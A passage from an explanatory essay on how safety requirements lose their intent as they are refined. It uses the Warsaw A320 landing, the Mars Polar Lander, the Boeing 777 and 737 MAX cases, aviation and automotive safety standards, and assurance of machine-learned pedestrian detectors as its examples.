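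The Warsaw landing did not violate the requirement as Hawkins and colleagues state it, because no spoiler or reverser opened in the air. To prevent air braking in flight, the software's condition must be true only when the aircraft is on the ground. To stop on the runway, the condition must also become true soon after the aircraft is on the ground. Only the second of these failed at Warsaw, and it concerns a different hazard, too little deceleration on landing (H-4.1 in the braking example).

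Anyone who forbids air braking until the aircraft is on the ground presumably wants the braking to work once it is. Hawkins and colleagues count this unstated expectation as part of the intent, and they ask engineers to show that requirements at different levels are equivalent. Equivalence is stricter than refinement, which could have been proved here because the designers had only removed braking, which the requirement allowed.

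Loosening the threshold would have made the spoilers less likely to stay shut on the runway but more likely to open in flight, and tightening it would have done the reverse. The aircraft weighed just under 59 tonnes, so the threshold required each shock absorber to carry only about a tenth of that weight. An engineer reviewing that figure might well have thought it low enough.

### The sentence that did not reach the software

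NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999 and lost it on 3 December 1999, during its descent to Mars. (Hawkins and colleagues give January as the month of the loss.) To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so investigators had to infer the cause. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the Special Review Board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) concedes that it can't rule out other failures but sees "little doubt" that the descent engines shut down too early.

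Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so the software had to react to the first leg that touched. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could set off the sensors for a few milliseconds.

The JPL Special Review Board traced three system requirements on touchdown sensing:

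1. The software samples the sensors 100 times a second. It starts before the lander enters the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant, but use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". The project later changed this to 40 metres.
2. It tests each sensor before using its data and ignores any that appear to have failed.
3. It treats two successive readings from one sensor as a touchdown.

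The engineers who wrote the software requirements carried over all of this except the restriction on altitude. In the resulting program, two successive "on" readings from a sensor set a flag that meant the leg had touched down. If this happened while the legs were unfolding, the sensor soon went back to "off", but nothing cleared the flag. At 40 metres the program tested the sensors, found them normal and enabled engine shutdown. The flag was still set, so the program stopped the engines. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second. Engineers corrected the program for the next lander with a single line that resets the flag.

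The missing sentence may not fully explain the error. The program did have a gate at 40 metres and could not stop the engines above that height, so a programmer who had seen the sentence might have taken "use" to mean acting on the data and concluded that the code complied. The Board says only that omitting the sentence may have led the designers to leave out the reset. The sentence was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but it mentioned neither. Nobody had written down what the restriction was for, so part of the intent was missing from the system requirements as well.

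The project had several chances to find the error:

- Engineers tested the legs on 16 June 1997 and recorded signs of the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the code without considering it. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.
- The unit tests checked the stated software requirements, so no test covered the missing one. The system tests left it out too.
- Testers simulated a sensor that was stuck on. The program correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence, but they didn't try a sensor that came on briefly.
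- On 4 June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running. A mistake in a drawing had led to incorrect wiring, so the software received no signal. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check it, but nobody repeated the unfolding.

Before the landing, hazard analysts had listed what probably destroyed the lander. After NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to analyse the coming landing. Their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software's design and testing to them. The description left them with no concerns, but it didn't match what the software did.

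Engineers found the error by accident. During a test of the next lander, one of them pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later cut out. Engineers then unfolded that lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber. Readings are 10 milliseconds apart, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always sets the flag. Each test produced at least one signal that long, which would have caused a crash in a real landing.

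### How often the requirements are at fault

Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at JPL, had already examined such errors on two earlier spacecraft in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993). Engineers had found 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo during integration and system testing. For each, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, which human error had led to it, and which weakness in the process had made the human error likely.

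The largest group was functions that were present but didn't do what the requirements called for, which made up 52% of the errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The others were missing operations (such as checks that input data are reasonable), faulty interaction with other components, and wrong values in a condition or limit. Of all the wrong-value errors, 73% were safety-related. When the A320's spoilers could open depended on conditions of this kind.

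Faulty interactions came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. The main human error behind the other groups was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and nearly half of those safety-related errors involved a missing requirement. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to originate in the requirements, while other errors originate more often in the design.

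Her sample probably favours that conclusion somewhat. Both spacecraft were JPL projects, and she counted errors that had survived until late testing. Programmers catch many plain coding mistakes earlier, when they test each unit against its requirements, but those tests can't catch mistakes in the requirements themselves. This problem affects the comparison between safety-related and other errors less, because both kinds had passed through the same earlier tests.

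Figures from other industries support the same conclusion but are easy to exaggerate. A set of tutorial slides, *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*, quotes a 1995 study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in which inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of 34 incidents (about 15). The slides present this figure under the claim that poor requirements cause most accidents, although 44% is less than half. They also quote a 2002 statement by the company Safeware Engineering that almost all software-related accidents of the previous 20 years could be traced to flawed requirements, but the quotation includes no count.

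Any such share also depends on who classifies the accidents. Hawkins and colleagues use Warsaw as a case of misinterpreted requirements. The Commission gave the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause, and said that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operations manual had also affected those actions. The cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. One investigator could reasonably classify this accident as a requirements failure and another as pilot error.

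### Why the top requirement can't hold all the detail

Hawkins and colleagues object to preserving intent by writing every detail into the top requirement, because the detail depends on later design decisions. Both accidents support this objection. Nobody could have specified a load of 6,300 kg before deciding to detect a landing by its effect on the shock absorbers. Likewise, nobody could have required the lander's software to ignore the jolt of the unfolding legs before choosing sensors that respond to it.

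Engineers learn some of the detail even later. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified nearly 200 anomalies on seven spacecraft systems in use. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, they argue that for many complicated embedded systems, engineers keep discovering requirements during deployment and beyond.

Someone who favours Ladkin's approach could answer that the top requirement doesn't need this detail. "The spoilers can open when, and only when, the aircraft is on the ground" covers both hazards at Warsaw without mentioning a shock absorber. The detail belongs in the mapping, which engineers have to write anyway once they choose their sensors. This answer seems right but incomplete. A two-sided requirement would at least have given reviewers a reason to look for landings that the software might miss.

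But "on the ground" can itself be unclear. Just after the first contact at Warsaw, the aircraft had one main gear on the runway and was still partly flying. Whether its spoilers should have opened then depends on whether it might have bounced back into the air, and on how open spoilers would have affected it if it had. Engineers can answer these questions for a particular aircraft only after they have designed it.

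### Checking each mapping

The remaining option is to check each mapping as engineers write it. In their paper on safety cases, Hawkins and colleagues make these checks part of the argument that a system is safe. At each level of the software design, engineers argue that they have divided and interpreted the safety requirements in a way that keeps their intent. Hawkins and colleagues stress that this takes more than traceability. On the Mars lander, a tool that links whole requirements could have shown the first system requirement as covered, since most of it did reach the software. To see that a sentence was missing, someone would have had to compare the contents.

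Recording reasons and assumptions would make that comparison easier. If the lander's altitude restriction had carried the note "because the sensors can give false signals when the legs unfold", the programmers would have had reason to ask whether their flag could store one of those signals. For the A320, the assumption was roughly that a landed aircraft soon either compresses both shock absorbers or spins up the wheels on both sides. Writing that down would make it easier to ask what happens to a fast aircraft on a flooded runway, but someone who knows about both the runway and the software would still have to ask.

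The knowledge is often spread over several teams. The JPL Special Review Board suspected that the lander's mechanical engineers had not told the software engineers about the false signals in time, and that the software engineers had not told the mechanical engineers how the program detected touchdown. The board recommended documenting how every hardware input to a software decision behaves, and having the engineers responsible for the hardware attend the software reviews. Lutz similarly advised in 1993 that teams should keep communicating when a project divides responsibility among them. That is hard to do when a carmaker and a supplier keep their designs secret from each other.

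Engineers can also test a mapping in simulation by searching for states where it gives the wrong answer. For the A320, they could vary the bank, speed, wind, water depth and tyre wear, and measure how long the software takes to register each landing. For the Mars lander, simulating a false signal of 25 milliseconds while the legs unfolded would have exposed the error. The engineer who pressed the button too early had, in effect, injected such a fault. The Board recommended deliberate fault injection of this kind after finding that the flight software had not been fully tested this way.

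A simulation includes only what its builders put in, so the faulty program would have passed every test on a model whose leg sensors stay off until touchdown. The Board found that the project had sometimes replaced physical tests with models that nobody had thoroughly validated. It repeated an old rule of spaceflight, to test as you fly and fly as you test. But a physical test can also miss a fault, as one did in June 1998 because the sensors were miswired.

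Designers can also make the system depend less on the mapping. The A320's crew could not override the software's conditions, and the Commission recommended that the manufacturer study an override that would let crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency. But with an override, a crew that wrongly believes it has landed could open the spoilers in the air. The pilots at Warsaw had the impression that both gears were down when only the right gear had touched.

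## Hazards created by design decisions

Software can preserve the full intent of its safety requirements and still be dangerous, because it also does things those requirements don't cover. The fourth of the York principles addresses this behaviour, which Hawkins and colleagues trace to unanticipated side effects or interactions of design decisions and to mistakes made during development. One such mistake affected a Patriot missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War. A number conversion in its software lost precision, and the error grew over time. The battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers.

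Engineers can divide "track incoming missiles" into parts without considering how the program stores numbers. To find hazards created by such design choices, they have to examine the design itself and ask what it might do besides its intended function.

### A failed sensor that came back into use

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through 38,000 feet when its displays showed that it was close to flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The nose pitched up and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet. Its indicated airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning activated. The captain disconnected the autopilot and later flew back to Perth by hand.

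The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and six gyroscopes. Its software was supposed to exclude any sensor that failed. The sequence was as follows:

1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one could still produce high values. The software excluded it.
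2. The unit restarted every time someone shut down and restarted the aircraft's electrical system. A maintenance memory held a record of the failure, but the software did not check that memory at start-up.
3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it, but began using accelerometer 5 again to calculate the data for the flight controls. The upset began about a second later.

Several reasonable decisions made this possible. The designers gave the unit spare sensors so that airlines could postpone repairs, and the rules let the aircraft fly with one failed accelerometer for four years. The error was in every version of the software, but other functions suppressed its effect in version 3. In version 4, released in December 1998, the developers revised those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. An analyst who had studied version 3 could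 have correctly concluded that a restart was harmless, but the revision would have made that conclusion false.

*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same incident. A unit masks a failure when it works around the failed part so that the rest of the system continues to run normally. Masking is the purpose of fault tolerance, but it also removes much of the pressure to make repairs.

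The manufacturers had tested every feature of the unit's navigation software. None of their tests combined a failure with high readings, a restart and a second failure, because the requirements behind the tests didn't include that combination. For version 8, which corrected the error, testers made several internal parts fail and then restarted the unit.

The upset was less severe because the flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those from a backup unit, which limited the effect of false values. Boeing had kept this safeguard even though analysis and testing during development had indicated that such values could not occur. The crew had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because the design was supposed to prevent that problem too.

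The Bureau calls the cause a latent software error, while Hawkins and colleagues treat it as an unanticipated side effect of the design. Which label is right depends on the exact requirement. If the unit was required never to use a sensor that had failed, the program violated the requirement. If the unit was required only to exclude a sensor when it detected a failure, the program complied, and the danger came from the decision to have the unit start afresh after each restart. The Bureau's finding that the testing requirements did not identify these conditions fits the second possibility better, but doesn't settle the question.

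### How verified components fail together

In *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help* (2013), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes two ways a system can fail after engineers have verified both its components and its design.

In an unanticipated interaction, one component disturbs the cooperation between others. Write A ∥ B for components A and B running together. Engineers prove

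A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q,

so A and B together provide property P, and A and C together provide property Q. But nobody has considered how C affects A and B, and with all three running, P fails:

A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P.

The airliner's braking problem fits this pattern if A is the brakes and their wheel-speed sensors, B is the autobrake and C is the anti-skid function. The brakes work with either function alone, but when both are running, anti-skid can stop the autobrake from braking.

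An unanticipated requirement is a property that the system needs but nobody thought to verify. Engineers may have proved other properties but overlooked this one because it can be described only in terms of the assembled system. Rushby compares this with phantom traffic jams, which form without any obstruction and can't be described in terms of one car's speed and brakes.

Philosophers call properties of this kind emergent, but Rushby suspects that the word is "more glitter than substance" here. He attributes both kinds of failure to ignorance of what the system needs, what each component can do or how the components interact. Adding the right detail to the model can make the failure predictable. He also says that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete airplanes and engines because components can interact in unanticipated ways.

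Whether such a failure refutes hazard coverage depends on where it leads:

- If an interaction violates P, and P states that some listed hazard does not occur, the system has entered a listed hazard. Hazard coverage survives. Cause coverage fails because the analysts did not identify the interaction. Requirement sufficiency also fails if every component met its requirements and every stated assumption held.
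- If violating S puts the system into a listed hazard, the analysts have missed another cause, and hazard coverage again survives.
- If violating S leads to a listed loss without passing through any listed hazard, hazard coverage fails, as it did for the smoke-filled cabin.
- If violating S leads to an outcome that nobody listed as a loss, the original claim did not cover it. The stakeholders have to decide whether to add it.

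The 777 incident involved a new cause of a known hazard. Any reasonable hazard list for an airliner includes loss of control in flight from any cause, and a stall is one way to lose control. Explaining the failure requires new terms, such as accelerometers and restarts, but that alone does not show that the hazard list was incomplete.

Rushby's argument also supports starting with the whole system. He notes that "collision" has no meaning for a brake or a steering mechanism, so engineers who start with these components may never write the requirement that matters most. Hazard analysts start with collisions, but their initial vocabulary can still be too small because nobody has yet seen the assembled system.

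### How standards send new hazards back up

An engineer who designs a component is often the first person who could notice a danger, but may not know what it means for the whole vehicle. The main safety standards therefore require engineers to send information back up, though they differ on which information.

- **DO-178C (2011), for software in aircraft.** A derived requirement is one that does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement, or that specifies behaviour beyond it. Developers must define derived requirements and provide them to the system processes, including the safety assessment. This applies both to high-level software requirements and to the low-level ones from which programmers write code. Developers also have to explain why each derived requirement exists.
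- **ARP4754B and ARP4761A (both 2023), for aircraft and their systems.** ARP4754B covers development and ARP4761A covers safety assessment. Engineers assess the failure of functions for the whole aircraft and then for each system. Preliminary assessments examine whether the proposed designs can meet the safety requirements, and may add new ones. Final assessments examine the systems and aircraft as built. Both documents are recommended practice, not law.
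- **MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023), for American military systems.** In a subsystem hazard analysis, engineers check that a subsystem meets its safety requirements and look for previously unidentified hazards in its design. They must update the analysis when the design changes, including the software design. A separate system hazard analysis covers interfaces between subsystems. Both are optional tasks that bind a contractor only if the contract includes them.
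- **ISO 26262 (2018), for road vehicles.** Engineers identify hazards at the concept stage, then analyse the system, hardware and software designs. If they find a hazard that no existing safety goal covers, they must add it to the original hazard analysis and assess it there. The standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that work as designed but are still dangerous.

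*Elaboration of Safety Requirements*, by Forsberg, Mårbring Isaksson and colleagues, gives an example of requirements that arise from one design decision. The example applies ARP4754A, the previous edition of the aircraft guideline, to a system that moves the flaps on an aircraft's wings. Wrong control of the flaps is one catastrophic failure, and it must occur less than once in 10¹⁰ flight hours. The designers chose a computer with two independent processing lanes, one to command the flaps and one to monitor the commands. Either lane can put the computer into a safe state.

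The choice of two lanes leads to six new requirements. One is that communication between the lanes must not compromise their independence. Otherwise, if the lanes exchange data to detect faults, a failure in that exchange could disable both. Nobody could have written this requirement before choosing two lanes. Under the method, engineers add all six requirements to the system specification and check them against the original safety requirement.

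Forsberg and colleagues developed the method after the team on an earlier project had refined its safety requirements late. The team did not check assumptions about software integrity during the preliminary assessment. Safety engineers therefore discovered only in the final assessment, when redesign is usually expensive, that a single cause could defeat supposedly independent protections.

Under DO-178C, developers send requirements to the system safety assessment process. The missing start-up check in the 777's software was probably an omission that nobody had written down as a requirement, so developers may have had nothing to send. The analyses in MIL-STD-882E and ISO 26262 also cover the design and could reveal an omission, but only if an analyst asks what happens after a restart.

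### What Boeing reassessed on the 737 MAX

The return path can fail even when a company has agreed to follow a standard that includes one, as happened with the 737 MAX. Boeing had chosen to meet the objectives of ARP4754A. Two of the aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. When one sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

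The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing's hazard list included MCAS wrongly moving the stabiliser to its maximum. For normal flight, Boeing rated this hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and immediately counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

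FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. Guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies that supported these times (JATR, 2019). It also found that manufacturers seemed to use the same four seconds as a design assumption for airline pilots, who, unlike test pilots, don't know that a failure is coming. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in four seconds.

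Boeing originally intended MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds, because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The limit on stabiliser movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian accident report as described in the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

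This made the assumption about pilots more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and stop before the pilot was expected to react. Moving it 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds, so how far it moved now depended on how quickly the pilot responded.

Boeing did reassess the hazard after the change, which makes the case more instructive than a simple failure to look again. The reassessment covered some questions and left out others:

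| Question | What happened after the 2016 change |
|---|---|
| Can pilots handle one full unintended activation at low speed? | Pilots tried it in a simulator, and Boeing rated it "minor" |
| Can they handle one at high speed? | Boeing judged its earlier evaluation still valid and kept the rating "major" |
| Can they handle a three-second runaway at low speed? | Boeing relied on engineering analysis, without a new simulator test |
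| Can they handle the other alerts that a false sensor reading causes? | Boeing did not simulate them |
| Do the certification documents describe the low-speed function? | Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary system safety assessment |

In the simulator, Boeing let the stabiliser run to its limit and beyond before pilots intervened, and the pilots could recover with the control column alone. This is reasonable evidence that pilots could handle one activation if nothing else was wrong. But testers produced the stabiliser movement directly, without simulating a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and caused the speed and altitude readings to disagree. The crews had several problems to interpret at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

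MCAS could also activate repeatedly. If the pilots stopped it with their trim switches and the sensor still gave a high reading, it moved the stabiliser again after five seconds. The Lion Air aircraft recorded more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in six minutes. The design assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to their total, so incomplete corrections could add up. For example, if a crew reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of position after four activations. Repeated activations could therefore move the stabiliser further than the "maximum authority" in the hazard list.

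The Indonesian report, in a conclusion quoted by AirInsight, also notes that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A more rigorous analysis might have shown that the assumptions about pilots behind the rating were wrong.

Little of this reached the people at the FAA who might have questioned it. JATR found that Boeing sent the agency a summary of the hazard assessment and kept important assumptions in internal documents. The information also arrived too late to influence the design. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Department of Transportation's Inspector General faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes to MCAS. Courthouse News reports that the Inspector General found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but certification engineers and the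 people who approved pilot training said they did not. JATR believes greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Investigators disagree about whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have helped. Boeing certified it as a modified 737, and the rules for modified aircraft require a new assessment only of changed parts and the areas they affect. Someone therefore has to judge which areas a change affects before analysing it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* argues that this process led designers to think of MCAS narrowly, as a separate addition. A special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation reported that the experts it consulted did not think a new certificate would have made the aircraft safer. Both bodies, however, wanted more attention to the combined effect of several changes.

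The MAX crashes do not refute hazard coverage, since unintended MCAS activation was on Boeing's list and loss of control is an obvious hazard for the whole aircraft. Boeing's analysis of how the hazard would develop was incomplete, and the crews could not do what Boeing had assumed pilots would do. Requirement sufficiency may still have held, because it requires safety only when all the stated assumptions are true, but it did not protect these crews.

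### Two readings of repeated analysis

Critics can cite these standards as evidence that a complete hazard analysis may not stay complete as the design becomes more detailed. If the first hazard list had been complete, they argue, engineers would not need to keep looking for hazards in each new design. Defenders can reply that engineers repeat the analysis to keep the list complete as the design changes.

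The doubter is right that the list of causes doesn't stay complete, since every new part adds ways to enter a hazard. The defender has a better case about the list of hazards. Engineers can prove for a model that the detailed system behaves as the upper level allows, but somebody has to repeat the analysis on the actual design to judge whether a real loss might fall outside the list. If repeated analysis keeps turning up new ways into the same few hazards, confidence in the original list should grow. A discovery like the smoke-filled cabin would show that the list was incomplete for the system as built, even if it matched the first description well.

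A repeated analysis that finds nothing new justifies confidence only if it could have found a problem. Boeing's 2016 reassessment left the rating unchanged, but it again tested pilots without the alerts that would accompany a failed sensor, so it could give little new evidence about how crews would react to one. To be useful, a repeated analysis has to re-examine the assumptions behind the earlier result as well as the result. For this reason, JATR recommended feedback paths throughout certification and asked that engineers evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

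As a broader reason for some optimism, Rushby cites Holzmann's estimate that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years, and observes that the accident rate does not. Current practice, including repeated analysis, apparently copes with much of the added complexity. Better training, maintenance and hardware could also keep accidents down, so the comparison can't show how much hazard analysis contributes.

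### What would make the loop stop

Under ARP4754A, engineers were to assess the effects of a derived requirement at progressively higher levels of the aircraft until they found no further effect. An aircraft has only a few levels, so this search must end. But if the engineers then change the design, they have to analyse the changed design too.

Engineers analyse a design, correct the problems they find, and analyse the corrected design, repeating this until a full round of analysis leads to no further change. A project may never reach this point, because a correction can introduce a new part with failures of its own. Reaching it also doesn't prove that the design is safe, since the analysts may have missed something.

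How much new hazard analysis a correction needs depends on its type. FAA (2022) lists three safety issues with the original MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser. Limiting how far MCAS can move the stabiliser mainly removes behaviour. Comparing two sensors adds a case, because engineers must decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If MCAS then switches off, someone has to check whether the aircraft is safe without it. JATR had already recommended that the FAA review how the aircraft behaves near a stall without such assistance. Corrections that only remove behaviour are therefore attractive, provided that the system can still perform its function.

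Engineers can also limit how much of the system each new analysis has to cover. Rushby recommends strong partitioning, which lets components interact only through intended channels, together with monitors that detect misbehaviour on those channels. In an earlier version of the slides for *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby suggests that these defences could allow properties of separate components to combine "reasonably safely". If the defences work, engineers who change one component can concentrate on that component and its permitted channels. However, software partitions don't block physical effects. Rushby's example is Concorde, whose tyres and fuel tanks had no software connection. In 2000 a burst tyre on one Concorde threw debris against a fuel tank, which ruptured and caused a fatal fire.

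Most projects stop analysing hazards when someone decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. MIL-STD-882E requires an appropriate authority to accept the risk of known hazards before people are exposed to them. That authority can't knowingly accept a hazard that the analysis missed, so the standard also requires the programme to keep identifying hazards after the system enters service.

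## Trained components inside an engineered system

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians is mostly an ordinary engineered system. Engineers choose its brakes, write its braking logic and can examine each design decision for new hazards. They also train a neural network to detect people in camera images. They choose the network's structure and training data, but nobody writes down how it tells a person from a lamp post. Analysts who work down from the whole car therefore reach a component with no written design to examine.

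### From stopping distance to detection range

The hazard is that the car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, and physics is enough for the first steps down. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), brakes at 7 m/s² and takes 0.5 seconds from a camera image to full braking. Its stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 21 m.

The detector must therefore report a pedestrian while the car is still at least 21 m away. If the camera takes ten images per second, the car moves 1.4 m between images, so a detector that needs four chances must be able to detect the pedestrian from about 25 m. Engineers can state and change the assumptions behind these numbers. For example, if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to about 31 m.

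The next requirement would be that the detector report every pedestrian within 25 m. To refine that, engineers would have to replace "pedestrian" with a condition on pixels, and nobody has written one that works. The A320's designers had to replace "on the ground" in a similar way, but they could write a rule about shock absorbers and wheels. After the Warsaw accident, investigators could read that rule and see which landings it missed. A detector's rule consists of millions of numbers set by training, and reviewers can't read it this way unless researchers learn to interpret them.

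### Data in place of a definition

Part of the appeal of machine learning is that developers can supply examples of pedestrians instead of defining what a pedestrian looks like. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, notes that people often regard the requirements as implicit in the data. But safety depends on rare events, and the data may contain few examples of those.

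The people who label the data also make decisions that a written requirement would otherwise contain. If the detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, someone has to decide which part of the body marks a person's position. One AMLAS example uses the part closest to the roadway. In a medical study that the guidance cites, a model's errors fell by a relative 30% when three eye specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

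*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete example of a trained component inside an engineered system. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. Its data contain eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The developers trained the detector on only three of the adults and kept the others for testing. All eight figures are upright, because the definition of a pedestrian in SMIRK's requirements excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road, including a person who has fallen in front of the car.

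### Requirements for a model and its data

AMLAS is a method for connecting such a detector to the safety requirements of the whole system. In its six stages, engineers define the scope, turn system safety requirements into requirements for the model, derive requirements for the data, train the model, test it on data that had no influence on the training, and test it inside the system. At each stage they write part of the safety case.

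Under AMLAS, the model requirements must reflect how much harm each kind of error could cause. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70, but an ordinary accuracy score counts each as one error. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Engineers also analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report them to the people assessing the whole system. The aircraft and car standards include the same upward reporting.

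Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK. Part of the resulting chain is as follows.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazards | The car misses a pedestrian, or brakes for a "ghost" when no pedestrian is in its path |
| System | Start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Detector | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds |
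| Performance | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m; in 99% of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image |
| Data | Include pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 m, from all angles, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h |

An engineer can check the reasons that connect the first three rows. For instance, Borg and colleagues compared the 4-second threshold with braking distances at different speeds. The performance figures are also traced to a requirement, but the argument that meeting them would satisfy it is weak. One of them, 93% accuracy within 80 m, appears in an AMLAS example. Borg and colleagues tested whether it worked for SMIRK, but they did not calculate it from a tolerable rate of collisions.

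The data probably strongly affect whether the detector meets the requirement about five-image sequences, because a detector trained without examples of a certain kind of clothing may miss the same person in one image after another. Yet the team's traceability table marks this requirement as unrelated to the data, and it has no link to any data requirement.

AMLAS produces a structured argument backed by evidence, not a proof. For SMIRK, the evidence consisted of 34 separate items. The argument depends on the system requirements being right and the test data resembling what the car will encounter. In SMIRK's simulator, almost nothing varied between scenes except the clouds and whatever the developers had added.

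The final tests also show that a car can hit someone even when the system meets its requirement. SMIRK started braking at the first possible image in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran toward a car travelling at 16 m/s. With the braking figures used above, the car would need about 26 m to stop, so it would have hit even a stationary pedestrian, and a better detector would not have prevented the collision.

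ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction. Borg and colleagues describe its process from a draft, shortly before ISO published the standard in 2022. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour, test the scenarios they know about, and then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet one. They add any hazardous scenario they find to the known ones. The standard specifies what a developer must provide, but lets the developer decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Borg and colleagues found that it worked well with AMLAS, which covers the model and data in more detail. In 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

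*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as the agency's first usable guidance on safety-related machine learning. The concept paper covered only Level 1 applications, in which the software assists a human, so it would not cover a network that steers an aircraft by itself.

### Four misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images, and the car fails to brake in time only if it misses the same person in four consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the probability is

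0.05⁴ = 0.00000625,

or about 6 in a million. If they are fully correlated, so that a detector that misses a person once also misses them in the next three images, the probability is 5%. That is 8,000 times as high, although the detector meets the requirement "miss at most 5% of images" in both cases.

Less extreme correlation can also matter. Suppose the detector always detects nine out of ten pedestrians but misses the tenth, who wears dark clothes, in half of the images of that person. The average miss rate is again 5%, but the probability of four misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 6 in a thousand, even if misses of the tenth person are independent from image to image. An engineer who writes only the average into the detector's requirement has left out the assumption that makes that average sufficient.

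In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a familiar way that organisations underestimate risk, which is to multiply several component failure probabilities they assume to be low and then ignore the tiny result.

SMIRK's results suggest that independence is a poor assumption. On test images that the developers had kept separate, the detector alone missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrians within 80 m, or 0.14%. If those misses were independent, about 3 of the 152,395 five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but Borg and colleagues counted 201 such sequences.

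The length of a run of missed detections can matter more than the average detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

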